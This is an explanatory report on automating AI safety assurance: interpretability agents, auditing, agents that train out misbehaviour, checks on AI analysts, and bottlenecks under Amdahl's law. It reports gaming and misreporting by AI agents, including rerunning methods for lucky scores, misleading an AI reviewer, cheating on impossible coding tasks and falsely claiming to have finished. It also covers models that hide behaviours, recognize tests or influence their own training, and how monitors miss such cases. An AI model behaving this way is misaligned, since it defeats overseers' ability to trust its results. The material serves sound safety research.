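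Better software can make an agent use its tools more, as the helper model did. Getting the agent to think of the right hypothesis is harder, which matters most when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. The hardest models in the set had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A larger model than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but the agent had advantages that a real auditor lacks, since it knew that every model had a hidden behavior and it could make ten guesses.

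### Explaining the parts of a circuit

Circuit analysis takes people hours, even for a short prompt. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HYVE, an agent built to do part of this work. HYVE starts with a circuit that somebody has already located and works out what each component does. It looks at the component's activations, proposes a role, and interferes with the component to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries another, up to a limit of three.

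The researchers tested HYVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components between them. Each transformer carries out a short program, so the researchers knew the right answers. In one example, the model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One component detects each "x" and another averages the results.

HYVE was best at naming roles when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, putting 79% of the components in the right one of five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 44% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, HYVE correctly described what the whole circuit does in 83% of cases. Its explanations of individual components were less reliable, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The model calls cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit.

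Most failures occurred when HYVE tested its hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models almost always proposed roles that followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time, but its tests more often left other explanations open.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to the coding agent Claude Code, running on the same Sonnet model. It identified the overall task as often as HYVE did, but it interfered with the model it was analyzing in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading that model. Those answers may be correct, but they are not evidence about the mechanism. A developer that relied on such an agent could mistake the results of a behavioral test for an understanding of the mechanism.

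HYVE's most impressive work was on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. The circuit includes several attention heads, components that move information between tokens. HYVE first proposed that one head carried the third number to the end of the prompt. Switching that head off had no effect, so HYVE proposed that it was a backup. HYVE then tested it with two stronger heads switched off, and this time switching off the backup did reduce accuracy.

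With Sonnet 4.6, HYVE explained eight of that circuit's ten components correctly and the other two partly. HYVE did worst on this real circuit with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that had been best at identifying tasks in the small circuits. With Gemini, HYVE got seven components wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it.

### When the agent has read the answers

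Researchers can also test agents on circuits that people have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published analyses and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1. A judge model compared the agent's explanations with the experts', and the agent at first appeared competitive.

The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about one of the circuits, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude listed the circuit's components and their roles from memory. During the experiment, it had not mentioned recognizing the circuit, and most of its explanations used different terms from those in the original paper.

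Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing scrambled data into its experimental results. Claude's accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but memory may have helped keep its accuracy up when less of the data was scrambled.

Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. In one published analysis, experts described an attention head as a "previous-token head", which should attend mainly to the token before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary examples of text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

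The comparison also showed no clear benefit from letting the agent choose its own experiments. A model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well as the agent, which used an average of 14 tool calls per component. If that holds more widely, developers could automate some circuit analysis with less compute than agents use. But the scoring covered only the final answers, so the agent got no credit for testing its explanation on new kinds of prompt.

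Haklay and colleagues suggest a way to check an agent's analysis without an expert's answer. If the agent groups two attention heads as doing the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights and see whether the model's output changes. By this measure, the agent's groupings were better than random ones but on average worse than the experts'.

### Choosing one feature out of 131,000

Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents used. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each agent had to find the feature that best matches a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features. The agent wrote texts with and without the concept, measured which features responded, and chose one. The researchers compared its choice with a feature that experts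 had selected. The table gives the best agent's average over 20 concepts.

| Measure | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from similar or unrelated text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's answers towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall, including how strongly the feature responds | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but much worse at finding features that can make the model express it. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements.

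However, the comparison on steering was somewhat unfair to the agents. They could measure how features responded, but they had no tool for steering the model before choosing features. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection already used for steering. Agents might do much better if they could test their candidates first. Agents running on more capable models also tended to score higher, which suggests that part of the gap will close without any special effort.

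### Ten failures with a score to improve

The most favorable evidence for automation comes from a task in which agents fix problems rather than find them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this work in a fellowship program run by Anthropic and published it in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behavior out of a small open model.

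Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. Another model checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see and build on each other's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours. They never saw the benchmark questions, and one further benchmark was kept entirely secret from them.

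The top method for each of the ten failures improved the score on the secret benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents used. This matters for assurance because a developer could search for a method on a small model and then apply it to a large one.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

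An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. The total costs are closer because the agents would work more hours. Five agents working for 48 hours would try about 150 methods for about $960, not counting the GPUs, while a researcher working for eight hours would propose one method for $1,200.

The comparison favored the agents, because they could see how a method scored and improve it, while the people had to submit ideas without testing them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the researchers disqualified methods that damaged the model's other abilities. A person who had seen that result could have tried to fix the problem.

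The agents' score was also the best of about 150, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by three points, the best score would be about eight points too high on average. The secret benchmark shows that the improvements were real, but not how far ahead of the people the agents were. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

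The methods may also have made the model worse at following precise instructions. The chosen method for every failure lowered the model's score on a test of this skill, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because the test had only 200 prompts, too few to confirm a drop of that size. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a lucky score. None of the 39 became a method the researchers reported.

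In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on a set of Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this score, so the result is weaker evidence of good behavior than a result on a test it was not targeting.

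### Research questions without a score

Assurance often involves questions that no benchmark can settle, such as why a model behaves strangely or whether an explanation is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such open-ended questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect data unlike a model's training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and rented GPUs to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work.

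The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own first attempts, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the author who reviewed the paper called "a huge leap".

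The agents also responded badly to criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, yet both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. In an audit, an AI analyst with these habits might think of the right explanation for a model's behavior, reject it after a weak test, and report that nothing was wrong.

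Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same faults appeared. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly.

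*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more optimistic example, a system of the same name for research on how AI models work. A person describes a topic, and separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. The system draws on 13,000 studies and 32 standard methods.

In one case, Mechanist trained a model to give unsafe advice about laboratory work and kept only the answers that a filter judged safe. It then trained a second model on those answers. The second model gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, up from 20.3% before this training. Training on safe answers from an ordinary model did not have this effect. Researchers already knew that models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, but Mechanist extended the finding to laboratory safety, a new and worrying setting.

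This shows that a well-equipped system can produce a useful safety finding. It is weaker evidence of how often such a system would do so, because Wang and colleagues chose which case studies to present. People also set the system's objectives and decided how to evaluate the results.

### What the delegated tasks have in common

Claude Opus 4.8 powered both Chen and colleagues' agents, which outperformed experienced researchers, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents, whose papers the authors rejected. A likely reason for the difference is feedback. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score for every attempt, so they lost little by trying a bad idea and knew when a new one was better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents got written criticism and had to judge for themselves whether to start again.

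Agents have taken over tasks where someone has already defined success and each attempt is easy to check. They can label features, run audits, write and repair the code for experiments, and search for training methods that raise a score. They are also nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that responds to a named concept.

Explaining circuits could be the next task AI systems take over, because experiments on the model can supply the feedback. For example, to test a hypothesis that an attention head carried a number, HYVE could switch the head off and observe the effect. Agents still need to get better at designing tests that would expose a wrong explanation, and they will have to handle circuits with far more than ten components.

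Agents get much less feedback when they search for unknown problems. An agent that suspects a hidden behavior can try to provoke it, but one that finds nothing gets no sign of whether it has missed something. It has to judge when it has looked hard enough, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked that kind of judgment.

Agents cannot replace the human participants in an uplift trial. People also still decide which dangers matter and construct safety cases, and none of these experiments tested whether agents can do either.

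Even when agents do well, people still have to prepare the benchmarks that measure their success. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand for every benchmark they considered. That takes far less time than inventing 1,601 training methods, and many agents can use the same benchmark. But when a new model fails in a new way, agents have no benchmark to work on until someone notices the failure and finds a way to measure it.

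## Who checks the AI analysts, and does that bring the human cost back?

An AI analyst could report on a new model within a day, but a developer needs a reason to trust the report before acting on it. People could check everything the analyst did, which might take as long as doing the analysis themselves. Or they could judge the analyst's work by test results, but then they need a reason to trust the tests.

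### The automation collapse argument

*Automation collapse*, a 2024 post from safety-case researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people have a lot of work either way. It distinguishes levels of automation by what people must check. Suppose a developer wants to train a new model not to deceive its users.

At the first level, people design the training method, and AI systems fill in details such as thousands of practice questions. People trust the result because they understand the method and have reason to think mistakes in the details won't ruin the result. At the second level, an AI agent invents the method, and people check how the trained model does on tests of deception. At the third, the agent also explains why its method should work, and people check the explanation, the code and the experiments. The post leaves aside a fourth level, where people trust the agent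 to know when it is right, because that would take more capable AI than such plans usually start with.

Suppose the developer accepts the agent's method because the trained model passed the tests. The scores would look the same whether the model had become honest or had learned to recognize the tests. Since nobody is checking the agent's reasoning, people have to argue that the tests would have caught a dishonest model. This is the collapse in the title. The agent invented the training method, but the developer's confidence rests on a testing scheme that people designed, and that scheme needs as much scrutiny as a training method written by people.

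Agents are also likely to get more bad methods past a test than people are, because they can try more methods. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of methods that don't work. A developer that tries one bad method has a 1% chance of being fooled. If agents try 1,600 bad methods, about 16 will pass, even if no agent is trying to cheat. The developer could limit how hard the agents search, but the post points out that people would still have to work out which limit is safe.

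Checking the agent's reasoning avoids the collapse but gives people more to do. Suppose the agent reports that the trained model still misbehaves and shows a conversation as proof. The agent may have searched through many rewordings of a harmless request until one happened to work as a jailbreak. The conversation looks natural, but users would almost never word the request that way, and the failure is weak evidence about whether the model is deliberately deceptive. To see this, a reviewer has to find out how the agent produced the conversation and decide what counts as realistic. One reader of *Automation collapse* added that before people accept an AI-written argument, they need reason to think they would notice if it were wrong.

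The post says automation might speed up progress a lot, but it asks developers to write a safety case for the whole scheme before the agents start work. It also suggests automating less where possible. For example, a developer could train an attacker model that only rewrites conversations to provoke bad behavior, instead of letting an agent research freely. Weaker models might be able to do this, and the setup would be easier for people to analyze.

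### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

In May 2026, researchers at the same institute published a broader warning. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if they are not secretly working against anyone.

Their argument is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can easily write down what makes it one. Deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small altered model apply to a large commercial one is much harder, and experts can all be wrong in the same direction.

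Human researchers make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers would find agents' errors harder to spot:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
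- Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may miss connections between the results.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may use concepts that people can't follow.

To illustrate the first reason with invented numbers, suppose a set of reports contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 97 of the 110, or 88%. If training removes all the obvious errors, the number of undetected errors falls from 13 to 8. But the reviewers now catch only 20% of the errors that remain, and anyone who relied on their earlier 88% rate would be far too confident in the reports.

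These reasons are mostly arguments rather than measurements, though the paper does cite developers' own figures for current models. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

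### Ten checks with one blind spot

Even if every result is right, someone has to combine the results into one judgment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new model has no hidden objective. The case is strong if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they could all fail.

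Suppose a developer runs ten checks on a model, and each misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all miss the same faults, the probability is 20%, the same as with a single check.

The middle column of the table covers a case between these, in which 5% of faults are invisible to every check and the checks are otherwise independent. Each check still misses 20% of faults overall.

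| Number of checks | Independent | 5% of faults invisible to all | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 20% |

A fairly small shared blind spot removes nearly all the benefit of the later checks. The developer would also have trouble noticing the blind spot, because the checks disagree often enough to look independent.

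AI systems from different companies could check one another's work, but their errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

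Researchers can convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number is:

*E* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this measure to nine models from seven families and found that they were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. That implies an average correlation *φ* of about 0.33 to 0.44. As *k* grows, *E* approaches 1/*φ*, so even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to no more than about three independent ones.

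This formula can still be too optimistic about rare faults. In the middle column of the table, the correlation between any two checks is only 0.21, which makes the ten checks worth about 3.5 independent ones. That many independent checks would all miss a fault about 0.4% of the time, but the ten checks all miss it 5% of the time. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an average can also hide the benefit of a checker that helps only on a small, identifiable set of cases.

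A checker that works differently may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the human ratings that defined the right answers.

Human reviewers also share biases, as do research projects that use the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing up a network of which pieces of evidence depend on which others, as engineers sometimes do. That would handle only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

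### The case that people can check most of the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), because much safety research can be tested by experiment. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

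He counts circuit analysis, auditing experiments and tests of training methods as ordinary science. They have advantages over biology, because researchers can observe and change anything inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. He expects the most trouble with threat models and safety cases, which are at least partly conceptual.

Reviewers can also use what they know about the process that produced a piece of work. A manager's code review might catch only innocent bugs, but that may be enough if the manager has good reason to think the programmer isn't deliberately hiding others. Similarly, people can study how an AI agent behaves on tasks they can check to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. For instance, they could train an agent on easy physics problems, then test how well the training carries over to harder ones they can still mark. Carlsmith accepts that this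 would not work on an agent that was deliberately misleading them.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the experimental work, because it involves many judgment calls. A red-teaming agent, for example, has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret a transcript. They also doubt that science's record of correcting its errors offers much reassurance. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and it took experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 to change their minds. Science recovers from such errors because researchers can be wrong for a while without disaster. A developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes a similar point about tasks where trial and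 error would be unsafe.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Carlsmith also thinks that mistakes in a safety case could do much more harm than mistakes in ordinary AI research, and that somebody has to combine the experimental results into an accurate judgment of risk. A mistaken experiment on a small model does little harm, and another team can repeat it. Developers could therefore hand many of the experiments behind a safety case to AI well before they let it decide what the results show about the overall risk. This division fits the saboteur test, where the auditing agent was much better at judging single transcripts than at summarizing them all.

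Carlsmith would also use automated experiments to improve the checking. Researchers could plant mistakes in arguments and test whether people find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another looks for them. Such exercises could replace the invented miss rates in the table with measured ones, at least for the kinds of error that people think to plant.

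### What the practical safeguards can show

Researchers who use agents already have several ways to check the agents' work. The system that Chen and colleagues built to fix ten kinds of bad behavior includes most of these checks.

The system froze each agent's short paper before training began, so the agent could not see a result and then invent a reason for expecting it. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed. These steps make the work much easier for people to follow, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent errors. The researchers removed the agents' shared forum, literature review and internet access to see what each contributed, but did not report a similar comparison for the frozen papers.

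There is better evidence for hidden tests, which can show that a high-scoring method is not a general solution. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could have with ideal training. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. On tasks the agents had not seen, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, and their second-best method made coding worse. When the team tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

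People have to design hidden tests carefully. Chen and colleagues wanted each one to cover the same cause of bad behavior in new situations. For example, lying under pressure is a different problem from following an instruction to lie, and fixing one may not fix the other. Hidden tests also become less reliable with use. The researchers used theirs to choose which methods to examine further, so they needed another test, a set of Petri audits, to judge those methods.

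The evidence for separate AI checkers is weaker. The monitor that caught the 39 cases of cheating ran on the same model as the agents. In eight of those cases, an agent had tried to mislead the AI reviewer. Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed, and shared blind spots seem most likely when a model checks copies of itself. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Some of their other protections don't depend on a model's judgment, so they would still work if an agent and its monitor made the same mistake. The operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, and the scoring program rejected any code that had changed since its approval.

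Spot checks by people can catch what the AI checkers miss, if people read enough. Suppose 16 of the 1,562 attempts that passed the monitor were dishonest. A person who read 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Reading 300 would raise the chance to about 97% but take 150 hours, at half an hour each. The same limit applies to the researchers' hand inspection of roughly 25 questions in every benchmark. Even if they found no wrong answers among the 25, about 11% of the answer key could still be wrong. These figures also assume that the reader recognizes the errors, which is doubtful for the kind that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

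### Whether validation has to be repeated for every model

Validation here means establishing that an analyst's tests and conclusions are trustworthy. For questions that a quick experiment or a good hidden test can answer, AI analysts could make the work scale mostly with compute instead of human labor, with modest validation. For other questions, the human work shifts from doing the analysis to validating it. This can still save a lot of time, because reading a sample of 1,601 attempts takes much less time than making them. Anthropic expects a similar shift, in which the main bottleneck could become evaluating research rather than coming up with ideas.

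Some validation work carries over to later models. People can reuse the argument that a test measures deception rather than confusion, and the software that protects hidden data.

Other parts of the human work recur with each new judge or model. An AI judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models for the opposite reason. Kim and colleagues therefore advise using questions with known answers to measure the error separately for every pair of judge and model. Measuring it may take only hours when people can label examples quickly, as in Bloom's comparison of judges with human scores.

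Benchmarks need attention too, because they become too easy. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the model they wanted to fix scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. A score above 0.9 left little to improve, and one near zero might have reflected a lack of ability rather than bad behavior. A more capable model can score above 0.9, and someone then has to find or build a harder benchmark.

The model used as the analyst also changes, and each new one needs the same fresh checks as a new auditor or judge in automated red-teaming. A developer will usually want its newest model to do the analysis, but only the old model has a record of reliability.

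Sometimes a new model undermines the whole argument. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training. Every study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once, and people would have to validate the methods again from the beginning.

The total amount of human work depends mostly on how often people have to repeat the full validation. Suppose that fully validating a method takes 1,000 hours and that a routine check on a later model takes 50. If the first validation holds for ten models, the total is 1,450 hours, or 145 per model. If people have to repeat it for the fourth, seventh and tenth models, the average rises to 430 hours. If every model requires it, the average is 1,000. Minor updates would probably need only the routine check. A new analyst, or a model that has learned to recognize the tests, could need the full 1,000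 hours.

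## How much faster can assurance become if only part of it is automated?

Suppose that assuring a new model takes people 100 working days, and that AI systems learn to do 90 days' worth of the work. However fast those systems become, the other ten days remain. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, which cannot share every step of a program between them. According to Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

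*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In this example *p* is 0.9. If the AI systems work 100 times faster than people, their part takes 0.9 days and the whole process takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9. Even if their part took no time, the process would still take ten days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

The human share, the fraction of total assurance time that still depends on people, grows as the rest of the work gets faster.

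| Change | Total days | Speed-up | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated work 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
| Automated work 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Automated work 1,000 times faster | 10.1 | 9.9 | 99% |
| Automated work 100 times faster, human work halved | 5.9 | 17 | 85% |

Once the automated work is 100 times faster, making it another ten times faster saves less than a day, while halving the human work saves five days.

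A small error in *p* can make a forecast badly wrong. A developer that expects to automate 99% of the work at the same hundredfold speed would predict a speed-up of 50. If AI systems can do only 95%, the speed-up is 17. New human work also reduces the speed-up. If checking the AI analysts adds five days of human work to the original ten, the process takes 15.9 days and the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 6.3.

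### A thousand years of work in a week

In 2023, Leike of OpenAI's Superalignment team said he hoped automated researchers would do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. A forum post that year applied Amdahl's law to this figure. A thousand years is 52,000 weeks, so doing that much work in one week requires a 52,000-fold speed-up. Even if the automated part took no time, AI systems would have to do about 99.998% of the work.

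In the post's more realistic case, an AI system writes a paper that would have taken a person 100 hours, and a person spends one hour reading and evaluating it. The speed-up is then about 100, or roughly two years of research every week. To reach a speed-up of 52,000, the person would have to evaluate each paper in about seven seconds.

However, Leike was hoping for a large total amount of research, and more readers can increase it. If 520 people each evaluated papers at this rate, together they could get through a thousand years' worth in a week. This works best when the papers are independent. If each paper builds on the last, work on the next one cannot safely start until somebody has evaluated the one before, so extra readers don't speed it up.

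### Time per model and models per year

Latency is the time one item takes, and throughput is the number of items finished in a given period. The assurance lag is a latency. In the example, one team could do its ten days of work on about 25 models a year. A second team would raise that to 50, but each model would still take 10.9 days.

More staff do shorten the lag when models are queued. Suppose a new model arrives every eight working days and the only team needs ten days for each. Every model then waits two days longer than the one before, and the tenth waits 18 days before anyone starts on it. A second team would eliminate the wait.

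Putting more people on the same model shortens the lag only if they can divide the work, which is easier with circuit analysis than with a safety case.

### What happened to code review at one company

Assurance is too new to provide good data on these effects, but software development has a similar mix of fast automated work and slower human checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

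The company reached its target after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

As the number of pull requests tripled, the median reviewer continued to comment on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through with no human review.

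The delays followed the same pattern. He and colleagues measured the time from the first work on a change to its completion. The threshold for the slowest tenth of changes rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among changes that received a written human comment, this threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company had recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through careful review.

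The study by He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were not unusually busy fixing bugs after AI-written changes. These measures would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain later. The study also covers only one company, which is too enthusiastic about AI to represent the average company. The same shortcut would be more dangerous in assurance, because a software company can usually reverse a bad change once it notices the problem, whereas an AI developer can't undo the harm that a released model has already done.

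Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar problem. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company cites Amdahl's law and says that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change as well. When Anthropic ran this tool on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time, so catching a third of them is valuable. But before replacing human reviewers with the tool, Anthropic would also need to know how often it would miss bugs that they catch.

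Finding faults faster can also make fixing them the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks in a security project, and that patching them then became the slow part. Assurance could face the same bottleneck if automated audits find problems in a model faster than people can explain and correct them.

### Agents that wait for people

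Agents still often need human help with AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. But more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

Even a brief intervention can cause a long delay, because the agent may have to wait for someone to notice. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes for a task that takes a person six hours, an 18-fold speed-up. If it stops once to ask a question and waits an hour for the answer, the speed-up falls to 4.5-fold, even if the answer takes seconds to write. A researcher can run other agents in the meantime, and OpenAI reports that its staff increasingly run four or more at once. That raises throughput, but the first task still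 takes 80 minutes.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. So far, high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two researchers said the bottleneck in coming up with research ideas is validation. They thought AI systems could easily produce many ideas but would be worse at telling good ones from bad.

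The automated part can't speed up without limit either. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 of the interviews, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If all the agents need to run their experiments on the same chips, doubling the number of agents may hardly increase *s*.

### When the amount of work can grow

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that this is almost never true in practice, because people with more processors tackle larger problems. He supported this with measurements from a computer with 1,024 processors. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, by Gustafson, Montry and Benner, reports that it was 502 to 637 times as fast as a single processor on problems of a fixed size, and 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast when the problems grew with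 the number of processors.

Gustafson's version of the law keeps the time fixed and asks how much more work fits into it:

*S* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*

Here *h* is the fraction of the time spent on the part that doesn't speed up. Suppose the developer in the example keeps its 100-day schedule. People still work for ten days, so *h* is 0.1, and AI systems work for the other 90 at 100 times human speed. Together they do work that would once have taken 9,010 days, about 90 times as much as before.

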